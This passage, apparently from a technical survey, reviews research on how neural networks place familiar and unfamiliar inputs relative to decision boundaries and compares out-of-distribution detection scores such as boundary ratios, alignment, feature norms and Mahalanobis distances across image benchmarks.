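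These results are compatible with neural collapse. Su, Zhang and colleagues tested the two together in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023). They trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG network on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs, until the features of the training images had collapsed, and then attacked the networks by changing each pixel value of those images by up to 8/255. The attacks succeeded on every image. The altered features moved close to the direction of another class's mean instead of scattering around the boundaries, a jump that Su and colleagues call "cluster leaping". When they chose the target class for each image, the features gathered around the target's mean direction, though their lengths varied. So a training image's feature can lie at the centre of its class region even though a barely visible change to the image moves it deep into another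 class's region.

Random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 per pixel value barely disturbed the collapsed features. Such noise has a total length of about 1.7, seven times the length of the perturbations that made the standard network of Paiton and colleagues misclassify nearly every image. But in 3,072 dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so its component along the direction that moves the feature towards the boundary fastest is typically only about 0.03. Images are therefore far from a boundary in most directions and close to one in a much smaller set of directions.

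The directions in which a boundary lies close to an image depend on the training data. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) moved training images slightly and measured how the boundaries changed. They found that networks respond very little to changes along image features that do not help distinguish the classes. Boundaries lie close to images only along features that help distinguish the classes in the training data, and small shifts in the training images can move the boundaries considerably.

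Adversarial training changes the stretch but does not prevent collapse. In Su and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, the features of clean and altered training images formed the same simplex frame, although the altered ones spread out more. TRADES, another method for making networks robust, penalises differences between the predictions for clean and altered images. It drove the training loss towards zero without producing a simplex frame, and the spread within classes remained about ten times as large as with adversarial training. Collapsed features are neither necessary nor sufficient for large distances from the boundary in pixels.

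## Measured distances for familiar and unfamiliar inputs

The feature of a familiar image may lie further from the decision boundaries than the features of unfamiliar images, even though a barely visible change to the image's pixels can move it across a boundary. Liu and Qin measured these distances directly, as did Demirel and colleagues. Both groups used d_j, the distance from a feature to the hyperplane between its predicted class and a rival class j.

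### Raw distances

Liu and Qin tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with cross-entropy, using the 50,000 ImageNet validation images as familiar inputs. The unfamiliar inputs came from iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes), and Texture (surface patterns). They removed the classes that overlap with ImageNet. For each image, they used the average of d_j over the 999 rival classes as a detection score.

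The AUROC was between 83% and 91%, so in that share of random pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image, the familiar image had the larger average distance. The overlap was still large, and a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted between 54% and 69% of unfamiliar ones.

Demirel and colleagues ran a smaller test to accompany their explanation of why cross-entropy pushes features away from decision boundaries. They trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on the handwritten digits of MNIST and measured distances to the boundaries for digits and for the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST.

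| Images | Mean distance | Standard deviation | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (familiar) | 5.86 | 0.62 | 2.69 | 7.49 |
| Fashion-MNIST (unfamiliar) | 4.77 | 0.82 | 1.99 | 6.66 |

If both sets of distances are roughly normal, these figures imply an AUROC of about 85%, close to Liu and Qin's results for raw distance on ImageNet. About 9% of the clothing images would lie further from the boundary than the average digit, and a threshold that accepts 95% of digits would also accept about 47% of clothing images. Demirel and colleagues do not state whether they measure distance to the nearest boundary or average it over rival classes.

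The gap of 1.1 units supports the claim that familiar inputs lie further from the decision boundaries, but the test did not control for the loss, so it does not show that cross-entropy produced the gap.

### Dividing by the distance from the mean

Liu and Qin also grouped images by how far their features lay from the mean of the training features. The average distance to the boundaries grew with this deviation for both familiar and unfamiliar images. An unfamiliar feature far from the mean could therefore be as far from the boundaries as a familiar feature near the mean. Within a group, the two kinds of image were much easier to separate, so their detector divides the average boundary distance by the deviation. The table gives the AUROC of each score on the ImageNet network, in percent.

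| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance to the boundaries | 90.51 | 85.55 | 83.05 | 86.79 |
| Distance from the training mean | 47.84 | 58.59 | 58.95 | 41.92 |
| Ratio of the two | 93.67 | 86.97 | 84.27 | 92.12 |

Distance from the mean is close to useless for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and on Texture the unfamiliar features were more often farther from the mean than the familiar ones. Dividing by this distance still improved detection on every test set, by 5.3 points on Texture and by 1.2 to 3.2 points on the others.

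The three-class example shows how dividing by feature length can help. Suppose the training mean is at the origin, a familiar feature of length 2 points along its class's weight vector, and an unfamiliar feature of length 4 is turned 40 degrees towards a rival class. The unfamiliar feature has the larger average distance to the decision boundaries, 2.65 against 1.73, but after division by length it has the smaller value, 0.66 against 0.87.

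In a simplex frame without biases, the average distance from a feature of length r to the boundaries of its class is r · cos θ · √(K/(2(K−1))), where θ is the angle between the feature and the weight vector of the predicted class. If the training mean is at the origin, the ratio is this distance divided by r, or cos θ times a constant. It therefore measures how closely the feature aligns with that weight vector, regardless of the feature's length.

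### What Liu and Qin's theory assumes

Liu and Qin support the detector with a model of feature space. In this model, familiar features form one bell-shaped cluster per class, all with the same spread σ in every direction, and the cluster centres form a simplex frame around the origin. Unfamiliar features are those more than 2σ from every centre. They also assume that the ball of radius 2σ around each centre lies inside its class region.

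They prove two statements about this model:

- Features further from the mean are, on average, further from the nearest boundary. This follows because the class regions are cones, so scaling a feature scales its distance.
- Among features at the same distance from the mean, those inside the balls are on average further from the nearest boundary than those outside. The proof moves a feature along an arc from a cluster centre towards a boundary and shows that its distance falls all the way.

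The second result depends on the model's assumption about where unfamiliar features lie. If they lie away from the centres, they are nearer the boundaries, but the model does not explain why a trained network would put them there. The derivation does not use cross-entropy.

The balls also contain few familiar features in high-dimensional feature spaces. In two dimensions, 86% of a cluster lies within 2σ of its centre. This falls to 5% in ten dimensions and practically zero in the 512 dimensions of a ResNet-18, where a typical feature lies about 22.6σ from the centre. Under the model's definition, nearly all familiar inputs would then count as unfamiliar.

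Liu and Qin's separate argument for the division assumes that distance from the mean has the same distribution for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Under that assumption, they prove that comparing inputs at equal distance from the mean cannot make the two groups harder to tell apart, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. If the assumption held exactly, distance from the mean would have an AUROC of 50%. Only iNaturalist, at 47.8%, comes close. The values for SUN, Places and Texture are eight to nine points away from 50%, so for those sets the assumption is at best an approximation.

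### Nearest, average and furthest boundaries

Detection is worst when it uses only the distance to the nearest boundary, even though that distance determines how far a feature is from a change of prediction. Liu and Qin averaged the k smallest distances for each image, divided by the deviation as before, and varied k. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, detection improved as k grew and was best when the average included all rival classes.

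Demirel and colleagues found the same with a score based on angles. Their method first moves the origin to the mean of the training features. It then projects the feature onto the hyperplane between its predicted class and a rival, and measures the angle at the new origin between the feature and its projection. The score is the largest such angle over all rivals. Multiplying every feature by the same number leaves the angles unchanged, so scores from different networks can be added. Summing the scores of three ImageNet networks cut the average FPR95 to 22.5%, against 25.0% for the best of the three alone.

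They present the angle as an improvement on Liu and Qin's ratio. The training mean, the feature and its projection form a triangle, and the law of sines gives

ratio for one rival = sin θ / sin α

where α is the angle of the triangle at the projected point. Demirel and colleagues argue that α adds noise, because sin α has nearly the same distribution for familiar and unfamiliar images. They show this with CIFAR-10 and Texture. If a boundary passes through the training mean, α is a right angle, sin α is 1, and the ratio and the angle rank inputs identically for that rival. The two can differ only when the boundary misses the mean.

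Their own ablation, on networks trained with a contrastive loss, suggests that α matters very little. The table gives average FPR95 in percent.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio, averaged over rivals | 11.85 | 32.78 |
| Angle, averaged over rivals | 11.84 | 32.76 |
| Angle, smallest over rivals | 32.02 | 79.15 |
| Angle, largest over rivals | 10.97 | 25.04 |

Removing sin α changes almost nothing when both scores are averaged over rivals. The improvement comes from using the largest angle, which is the angle to the boundary with the least plausible class. The angle score's advantage is less clear for networks trained with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, its average FPR95 was 30.9%, against 31.1% for the ratio. For a plain ResNet-50 on ImageNet, its FPR95 is 43.6%, 44.6% or 49.3% in different tables of the paper, against about 51% for the ratio.

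The distance to the nearest boundary is a weak signal, probably in part because ImageNet contains many similar classes, such as dog breeds. Like the ambiguous inputs described earlier, a familiar photograph of one breed can lie close to the boundary with another breed but far from the boundaries with hundreds of unrelated classes. The description of familiar inputs as "deep inside their class cones" therefore fits the average distance better than the nearest one.

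### Alignment and feature length

*Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (Liu and Qin, 2023) presents a second detector, which measures alignment directly. It subtracts the mean training feature from each feature and takes the cosine of the angle between the result and the weight vector of the predicted class. Neural collapse implies that this cosine approaches 1 for training images. Liu and Qin proposed that, before collapse is complete, the cosine also moves toward 1 for unseen familiar images but not for unfamiliar ones.

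Throughout the training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, familiar images had a higher average cosine than unfamiliar images, which came from SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. By epoch 50, the full detector reached an AUROC of 94.4% on SVHN, compared with 91.3% for softmax confidence (the highest class probability).

The full detector multiplies the cosine by the length of the predicted class's weight vector, because classes with longer weight vectors tend to have larger regions and less compact features. It then adds a small multiple of the feature's L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The next table breaks the detector into its parts and gives AUROC in percent on five test sets, using the ImageNet ResNet-50. The first two test sets contain classes that resemble those of ImageNet.

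| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Texture | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine alone | 65.82 | 79.92 | 90.43 | 91.36 | 89.00 |
| Cosine × weight length | 66.81 | 80.20 | 92.67 | 91.87 | 90.51 |
| L1 norm alone | 68.80 | 68.28 | 90.86 | 88.16 | 78.47 |
| Full detector | 73.90 | 83.46 | 96.95 | 96.63 | 92.98 |
| Boundary ratio | 70.66 | 82.60 | 93.70 | 92.11 | 91.17 |
| Softmax confidence | 72.09 | 79.95 | 88.41 | 82.43 | 84.86 |

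The cosine separates familiar from unfamiliar images well on the last three sets, which is the best direct evidence that unfamiliar features align less. The cosine and the boundary ratio also have similar scores, as the simplex-frame formula predicts.

In a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the L1 norm of the features separated familiar images from iNaturalist images with an AUROC of 91%, compared with 48% for Euclidean distance from the training mean. The entries of a ResNet feature are never negative, so the L1 norm is their sum, and it is large when many entries are active at once. Unfamiliar images seem to activate fewer entries, or activate them less, without lying closer to the training mean. When Liu and Qin replaced the L1 norm in the detector with the Euclidean norm, the average gain over the score without any norm fell from 4.4 points to 1.4. Using the largest entry instead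 gave no gain.

Liu and Qin attribute the difference in length to neural collapse, since familiar features must spread out to form a simplex frame and training doesn't push unfamiliar features to do the same. But the difference doesn't appear in every network. On their CIFAR-10 network, adding the L1 norm left the average AUROC unchanged at 90.5%.

### Unfamiliar classes that resemble familiar ones

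All the detectors do worse on SSB-hard and NINCO, whose classes are closer to those of ImageNet. Demirel and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 71.2% on SSB-hard and 85.9% on NINCO using the angle score with ResNet-50. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the detector accepted 86% of the SSB-hard images, compared with the 95% that random guessing would accept.

Larger or better-trained networks did not close the gap. Across nine networks, including several transformers, the AUROC ranged from 69% to 77% on SSB-hard and from 78% to 91% on NINCO. On SSB-hard, the ResNet-50 boundary ratio did slightly worse than softmax confidence, which requires no geometric measurement. Demirel and colleagues' explanation that unfamiliar inputs "do not match strong class-specific patterns" applies less well to an unfamiliar animal that shares most of its visible features with a familiar one.

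The gap also narrows when the familiar images are corrupted. Liu and Qin added mild noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions to the CIFAR-10 test images and kept the same unfamiliar sets. The average AUROC of the boundary ratio fell from 94.2% to 91.9% at the lowest severity and to 90.9% at the next. The classes had not changed, so the ratio partly measures how closely an image resembles the training images.

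### Distances to all the class means

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, measured distances from features to class means instead of decision boundaries. They scaled every feature to length 1 and used the Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to directions in which training features vary more. Familiar images had one small distance and many large, similar ones, while unfamiliar images had a less pronounced minimum. Kim and Yoon's detector therefore combines the distance to the nearest class mean with the variance of the distances across classes.

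They compared it with both of Liu and Qin's detectors on three ImageNet networks, two of which are transformers (Swin-B and ViT-B). The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over the five test sets above.

| Score | ResNet-50 | Swin-B | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary ratio | 86.22 | 84.44 | 82.90 |
| Alignment | 84.54 | 84.39 | 82.72 |
| Alignment and L1 norm | 88.17 | 84.44 | 82.91 |
| Nearest class mean | 87.05 | 88.29 | 87.90 |
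| Nearest class mean and variance | 88.24 | 89.49 | 88.20 |

The boundary ratio and alignment again give similar results. The L1 norm adds 3.6 points on ResNet-50 but at most 0.2 on the transformers, so the difference in length between familiar and unfamiliar features depends on the architecture. On the transformers, detection works better with class means than with boundaries.

Kim and Yoon analyse an idealised case in which the class means form a simplex frame around the origin and each feature has length 1. The variance of the squared Euclidean distances to the class means is then 4R²ρ/(K−1), where R is the length of the class means and ρ is the share of the feature's squared length that lies in the space they span. In a collapsed network, the weight vectors span the same space, so any part of the feature outside it adds length without moving the feature relative to a boundary. A feature's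 alignment with a weight vector can therefore be at most √ρ, and a low ρ is enough to give a low boundary ratio.

Familiar inputs had the higher average ρ in all 22 combinations of network and test set where the feature dimension was at least the number of classes. However, the values for familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlapped heavily. The variance of the Mahalanobis distances, used alone as a detector, reached an AUROC of only 59.9% and did slightly worse than chance on Texture.

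The theorem that guarantees a higher variance for familiar inputs assumes that unfamiliar features are nearly perpendicular to every class mean. With 1,000 classes, the angle must be within 1.8 degrees of a right angle. A stronger version drops this condition but assumes that familiar features lie entirely in the space spanned by the class means. Like the clusters in Liu and Qin's model, these arrangements of features are assumed rather than derived from the loss. Adding the variance raised the AUROC by 0.3 points for ViT-B and by 1.2 points for each of the other two networks. ViT-B has 768 feature dimensions, which are too few for a simplex frame of 1,000 classes.

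### Cross-entropy compared with a contrastive loss

Liu and Qin also applied the boundary ratio to networks trained with the supervised contrastive loss. This loss pulls the features of images with the same label together and pushes those with different labels apart. It compares images only with each other, and a linear last layer is fitted afterwards, so no class weight vectors or boundaries exist while the features are being learned.

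| Training | Accuracy | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 94.21% | 31.09% | 94.20% |
| CIFAR-10, contrastive | 94.64% | 11.85% | 97.60% |
| ImageNet, cross-entropy | 76.65% | 51.19% | 89.26% |
| ImageNet, contrastive | 77.30% | 32.79% | 92.84% |

Liu and Qin report an FPR95 of 37.79% for the contrastive network on ImageNet, but the results on their four test sets average 32.79%, and Demirel and colleagues report 32.78% for the same detector. The contrastive networks separated familiar from unfamiliar images much better than the cross-entropy networks did, with almost equal accuracy. A gap in relative boundary distance therefore does not require features trained with cross-entropy.

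The comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss, because on CIFAR-10 the contrastive network trained for 500 epochs and the cross-entropy network for 100. Each result also comes from a single network. The advantage of contrastive training shrinks when the unfamiliar classes resemble the training classes. With the angle score, it raised the AUROC of ResNet-50 only from 71.2% to 71.4% on SSB-hard and from 85.9% to 86.5% on NINCO.

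The contrastive ResNet-50 also changed which measurements worked. In the comparison by Demirel and colleagues, the five detectors that use raw logits or feature length, including Liu and Qin's alignment detector with its L1 term, had an FPR95 between 96% and 99%, worse than random guessing. The boundary ratio, which divides out feature length, had an FPR95 of 32.8%. In that network, unfamiliar features differed from familiar ones in direction, and scores that increase with feature length or logit size gave misleading results.

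The boundary ratio's AUROC can also differ between networks trained with the same loss. Liu and Qin tested it on two ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy. On SVHN, its AUROC was 96.1% with their own network and 87.5% with one from the OpenOOD benchmark, although the OpenOOD network was slightly more accurate (95.06% against 94.21%). This 8.6-point gap is larger than the 2.9-point gap between Liu and Qin's cross-entropy and contrastive networks on the same dataset.

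## Why unfamiliar inputs often land nearer a boundary, and when they do not

Cross-entropy leaves open where the features of unfamiliar inputs land, so their tendency to lie nearer the boundaries needs an explanation of its own.

In a simplex frame without biases, a feature's average distance from the boundaries of its class region is proportional to its length times its alignment (cosine similarity) with the predicted class's weight vector. An unfamiliar feature can therefore lie closer to the boundaries than a familiar one because it is shorter, less well aligned, or both. If its alignment is two-thirds that of a familiar feature, it must be 1.5 times as long to have the same average distance.

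### How much room the last layer leaves near its boundaries

In published tests, softmax confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of roughly 75% to 99%, and methods designed for the purpose typically add only one to five percentage points. Many researchers nevertheless hold that softmax confidence cannot be used to identify unfamiliar inputs, because a standard network has no mechanism for recognising them. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) attribute the test results to training, which spreads the class weight vectors evenly, and to the earlier layers, which mostly pass on patterns that distinguish the training classes.

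The spread of the weight vectors determines how much of feature space counts as uncertain. A detector that accepts 95% of familiar inputs flags an unfamiliar input only when the network is less confident about it than about nearly all familiar ones, which roughly means that its feature lies closer to a boundary than 95% of familiar features do. A last layer that leaves a larger uncertain zone gives unfamiliar features more room to land in it. Pearce and colleagues argue that this zone is largest when the weight vectors form a simplex frame and the familiar features cluster tightly around them.

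In small convolutional networks, ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and an EfficientNet trained on ImageNet, the biases were small, the weight vectors had similar lengths, and the cosines between them were close to −1/(K−1) for K classes. The networks matched this arrangement less closely when there were many classes, where related classes such as dog breeds had weakly positive cosines.

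To test whether the arrangement of the last layer's weights affects detection of unfamiliar inputs, researchers froze that layer of a small convolutional network in various configurations. They trained the other layers on three classes of handwritten digits and used images of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. Every configuration reached about 99.5% test accuracy, but the AUROC was high only when the last layer was a frozen simplex frame or was free to train. The other configurations also had a higher cross-entropy loss.

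In this experiment, networks with the same accuracy on familiar inputs placed unfamiliar ones very differently. The test was small, with one architecture, one pair of datasets and two passes through the training data, repeated three times. One configuration, called the stack, also needed weight vectors that changed during training, because the optimisation could otherwise fail.

Pearce and colleagues also trained a small network on points in the plane. Its last layer again had evenly spaced boundaries, but points far from the training data landed in regions of high confidence. Whether unfamiliar inputs land near a boundary therefore also depends on the layers that produce the features.

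### Layers that respond to class-specific patterns

Many image classifiers are built from convolutional filters, which respond most strongly when a patch of their input matches the pattern of their weights. Training adapts the later filters to patterns that distinguish the training classes. Pearce and colleagues argue that an unfamiliar image rarely contains these patterns, so its feature vector tends to be short. When it does contain some, they seldom occur in the combinations found in training images, so the vector points in an unusual direction.

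In ResNet-18s each trained on one of five small image datasets, with the other four as unfamiliar inputs, feature length and the highest cosine with any class weight vector both tended to be lower for unfamiliar images. In another experiment, networks of increasing depth were trained on handwritten digits or clothing, with the other dataset as unfamiliar. Accuracy soon levelled off, but detection of unfamiliar images kept improving as layers were added, which suggests that depth strengthens the filtering.

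Another experiment used random images rather than ones people had chosen. It shrank the digits to 9 by 9 black-and-white pixels, which allows 2⁸¹ possible images, and sampled 2²⁷ of them, about 134 million. The images the trained network classified with the highest confidence were noisy but resembled digits. This supports the idea that the network responds to digit-like patterns, although the sample is a tiny fraction of all possible images and random pixels rarely form anything like a photograph.

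### When lower alignment means lower confidence

The filtering argument requires short or poorly aligned features to produce low confidence. If the last layer has no biases, shortening a feature shrinks all its logit gaps in proportion, which lowers confidence whatever the weight vectors are. Whether poor alignment also lowers confidence depends on the last layer.

With two classes and opposite weight vectors of equal length, the confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−2c · cos θ)), where c is the length of the feature times the length of a weight vector and θ is the angle between the feature and the nearer weight vector. Confidence therefore falls as θ grows. Pearce and colleagues extend this to a simplex frame of three classes. They also offer a proof for many classes, in which they treat the weight vectors as perpendicular and consider a feature that turns towards other weight vectors or out of the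 space they span.

For layers that are not symmetric, they give a counterexample with weight vectors (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Of the two features of length 1 in the first two rows of the table, the less aligned one gets the higher confidence and lies further from its nearest boundary.

| Layer | Feature | Alignment | Confidence | Nearest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not symmetric, three classes | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
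| Not symmetric, three classes | (0.9, −0.44) | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Simplex frame, four classes | Length 5, turned 47° towards a rival | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Simplex frame, four classes | Length 5, turned 51° away from a rival | 0.63 | 0.84 | 1.44 |

The last two rows show that symmetry is not enough either once there are four classes. A feature that turns directly away from one rival class approaches the boundaries with the other two more slowly than a feature that turns towards one rival approaches that rival's boundary. It can therefore turn further and still give a more confident prediction. The proof for many classes does not cover comparisons like this one, in which the less aligned feature is also further from its closest rival.

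The average distance depends only on the feature's length and alignment in a simplex frame with any number of classes, and it falls from 2.80 to 2.57 between the last two rows. At a given length, poorer alignment therefore guarantees a smaller average distance, but it does not guarantee a smaller distance to the nearest boundary or lower confidence.

### Features that shrink from layer to layer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that networks' predictions tend to move towards a constant value as inputs become less like the training data. This value is close to the best constant guess, which is the prediction with the lowest average training loss if the network has to ignore its input. For cross-entropy, the best constant guess is the frequency of each class in the training set, so with ten equally common classes it gives each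 a probability of 10%.

They tested this on eight datasets:

- CIFAR-10, with noise and other corruptions added to the test images
- ImageNet, with sketches and artistic renditions of its classes
- OfficeHome, which shows household and office objects in several visual styles
- two BREEDS datasets, one of living and one of non-living things, in which the test images come from new subclasses of the training classes
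- Amazon reviews, with different users in the test set
- SkinLesionPixels, with skin images from patients in different countries
- UTKFace, photographs of faces for predicting age, with blur added

The networks included ResNets, VGG-style networks and the language model DistilBERT. Their training losses were cross-entropy for classification, squared error for predicting the reward of each possible decision, and a Gaussian likelihood for predicting a number and its uncertainty.

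For each test set, Kang and colleagues trained a separate, simple model to tell its inputs from the training inputs, and used this model's average certainty to measure how far the data had shifted. They also measured how far the network's predictions were from the best constant guess. The predictions came closer to that guess as the shift grew, and this trend was fairly consistent across datasets, losses and architectures.

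These shifts mostly keep the classes the same (a sketch of a dog is still a dog), whereas most of the detection experiments use inputs from classes that the network never encountered. The Amazon result also needs some caution, because Kang and colleagues kept only the shifted reviews that the network misclassified. Networks tend to be less certain about their mistakes, so this selection may itself have moved the predictions towards the constant guess.

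Experiments to explain this pattern used networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tested on rotated digits and noisy photographs. In the later layers, the signal left after multiplication by the layer's weights shrank as the rotation or noise increased. The features of shifted inputs were also less aligned with the directions to which the weights respond most strongly, so each multiplication lost more of them. The same trends appeared in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and in smaller networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

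As the signal shrinks, the biases determine more of the output. Kang and colleagues set the signal at a late layer to zero and calculated what the remaining biases would produce. This output was close to the best constant guess for both the cross-entropy and the squared-error networks.

Kang and colleagues' theory covers the simpler case of two classes and deep ReLU networks without biases in the hidden layers. Gradient descent on such networks favours weight matrices that respond strongly to very few directions. They prove that if the features at some layer have almost no component along a particular direction, the network's output is small. They hypothesise, but don't prove, that unfamiliar features lack this component because training does not optimise the network on those inputs. Their measurements agree with this hypothesis.

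An input that drifts to the best constant guess reaches a decision boundary only when the classes are equally common. Suppose 90% of the training examples belong to class 1 and 10% to class 2, and the two weight vectors have length 1 and point in opposite directions. The best constant guess then gives class 1 a probability of 0.9, which requires a logit gap of log 9, or about 2.2. An input whose signal vanished completely would lie about 1.1 from the boundary, on the class 1 side.

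Kang and colleagues also report exceptions, including adversarial versions of MNIST digits. These images were easier than ordinary test digits to distinguish from the training data, yet the predictions for them were further from the best constant guess. Their features were longer than those of the original digits throughout the network, perhaps because the attack makes them match the weights more closely.

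The other exception concerns age prediction. Blurring the photographs shortened the features, while adding impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, lengthened them and raised the predicted ages. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore produce a strong signal if it contains a pattern that the network uses.

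### Scaled-up inputs

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that unfamiliar inputs can also produce arbitrarily high confidence. As Pearce and colleagues describe the result, multiplying any input by a large enough number makes a ReLU network's prediction as confident as one likes.

The argument is simplest for a ReLU network without biases. Multiplying the input by α > 0 multiplies every feature and logit by α, so as α grows, the gaps between logits grow without limit and the highest probability approaches 1. A ReLU network with biases is still linear within each of a finite number of pieces of input space. A straight line outwards from the origin eventually stays within one piece, where the logits change at constant rates. One logit's lead over the others then grows without limit, unless the fastest-growing logits grow at exactly the same rate.

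Scaling also increases the distances. In the three-class example, suppose an unfamiliar input has a feature of length 2 that is turned 40 degrees towards a rival. The feature lies 0.68 from its nearest boundary, and the predicted class gets a probability of 0.75. If the network has no biases, multiplying the input by 10 moves the feature to 6.8 from that boundary and raises the probability above 0.9999, although its alignment has not changed. The feature is then farther from a boundary than a familiar feature of length 2 that points exactly along its weight vector, which lies 1.73 away.

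Pearce and colleagues reply that scaled-up inputs are not a realistic concern for images, because pixel values have a maximum. If an image's brightest pixel is at half the maximum, scaling can at most double the image, and so at most double its distances from the boundaries in a network without biases. They also question whether a brighter picture of a digit should count as unfamiliar. Scaling is the most obvious way to make an outlier in a plot with two input dimensions, and they argue that such plots have led people to expect the same behaviour from deep networks on images.

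The reply makes the theorem matter less in practice, but it doesn't show that inputs within the allowed range have short features. Kang and colleagues' adversarial digits are a counterexample. Pearce and colleagues note that others have constructed unfamiliar images that networks classify with high confidence, and they restrict their claims to unrelated datasets not chosen to fool the network.

### Unfamiliar features that are longer than familiar ones

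Unfamiliar inputs do not reliably have shorter features, so feature length alone is not always a good way to detect them. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, built a detector based on feature length and found that the last block of layers was often the wrong place to measure it. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, unfamiliar images activated the last block strongly, so their feature lengths there were hard to distinguish from those of familiar images. In the block before it, unfamiliar images had clearly smaller activations than familiar ones.

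Their detector sets negative values in a block's output to zero, computes the length of each channel, and averages these lengths. To choose the block without real unfamiliar images, they cut training images into nine tiles, shuffled the tiles, and picked the block in which the original images had the longest features relative to the shuffled ones. The table compares the detector with softmax confidence, using the average AUROC in percent over six unfamiliar datasets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet.

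| Training set and network | Chosen block | Feature length | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | One before last | 94.4 | 91.9 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | One before last | 97.3 | 91.8 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | Two before last | 91.2 | 88.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | One before last | 91.6 | 82.0 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | Last | 94.1 | 81.2 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV3 | Last | 90.3 | 81.6 |

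Feature length can be a strong signal that an input is unfamiliar, but in four of the six networks the signal was strongest in a block before the last one. An input's distance to the decision boundaries depends on the features that reach the last layer, so a short feature in an earlier block doesn't by itself bring the input closer to a boundary.

Yu and colleagues also rescaled the last block's features to the length of the chosen block's features before calculating softmax confidence, keeping their direction the same. This raised the ResNet-18's average AUROC from 91.9% to 94.7%, so the original lengths had made unfamiliar images look more familiar than their directions warranted.

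They attribute the long features partly to the order of operations in a ResNet block. Batch normalisation just before the block's final addition can enlarge the values for unfamiliar images, and the addition passes the enlarged values on. When they moved batch normalisation and the ReLU ahead of the convolution, the detector's average AUROC on the ResNet-18 rose from 94.4% to 95.9%.

Feature length also depends on an image's visual complexity. Simple images, such as photographs of house numbers, had small activations in every block except the last. Complex scenes had larger activations than familiar images in the early blocks, and smaller ones only deeper in the network. On Places365, a dataset of scenes about as complex as CIFAR-10 images, the length detector scored 84.6% on the ResNet-18, while softmax confidence scored 88.4%.

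Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that in many large networks, with and without pretraining on a larger dataset, unfamiliar natural images often have longer features than familiar ones, rather than shorter. They compared ImageNet images with images of other classes from the NINCO dataset. Artificial noise images tended to have short features.

The difference in length is not universal. Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet models for detection, but report the difference as a tendency and do not claim it for all 44. In a SwinV2-B, a transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, a large share of the NINCO images had fairly short features. Müller and Hein also note that earlier reports of shorter unfamiliar features were based mostly on simple networks trained long after they had fit their data.

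Müller and Hein then tested how much detection depends on feature length, using a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance from a feature to the nearest class mean. In many of their models, this distance was large for long features and small for short ones, whether or not the image was familiar. In the SwinV2-B, the detector classified every unfamiliar feature as familiar when they halved the features' length, and none when they doubled it. A detector based on raw boundary distance would respond in the opposite way, because short features lie closer to the boundaries.

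Scaling all features to length 1 before computing the Mahalanobis distance improved detection in 41 of the 44 models and reduced the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers trained with a particular recipe of augmentation and regularisation, and Müller and Hein show that networks trained with this recipe and pretraining already have features of similar lengths. Part of the gain comes from the Mahalanobis distance working poorly when feature lengths vary, so the gain does not measure how much information the lengths contain. But it shows that feature directions alone can separate many unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

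The short features of artificial noise and plain images still pointed in directions unlike those of familiar images. Across 17 kinds of these images, the ordinary Mahalanobis detector accepted at least 10% of the images for 5 kinds with a ConvNeXtV2, 10 with a SwinV2 and 14 with a transformer pretrained on images and captions. After the features were scaled to length 1, it accepted less than 10% for every kind.

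### Unfamiliar features in the same place as familiar ones

Some unfamiliar inputs lie far from the boundaries, and a detector can fail on them for two reasons. Their features may lie in regions where the classifier is confident but no familiar features lie, which Pearce and colleagues call extrapolation. Or their features may coincide with those of familiar inputs, which Pearce and colleagues call feature overlap. A better score could still detect extrapolated features, but no score computed from the features alone can separate inputs whose features coincide.

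To estimate how much extrapolation and overlap each contribute, they used the ResNet-18s, each trained on one of five datasets, with the other four datasets as unfamiliar inputs. They compared a detector based on the entropy of the softmax probabilities with one that estimates the density of familiar features across feature space. The density detector can flag any feature outside the familiar clusters, even one far from every boundary, so they attributed its advantage over the entropy detector to extrapolation. They attributed its remaining shortfall from a perfect AUROC to overlap. Rounding of extreme probabilities, a third possible cause, contributed nothing in these networks.

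| Training set | Softmax entropy | Density | Lost to extrapolation | Lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3 | 99.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7 | 98.5 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9 | 93.2 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
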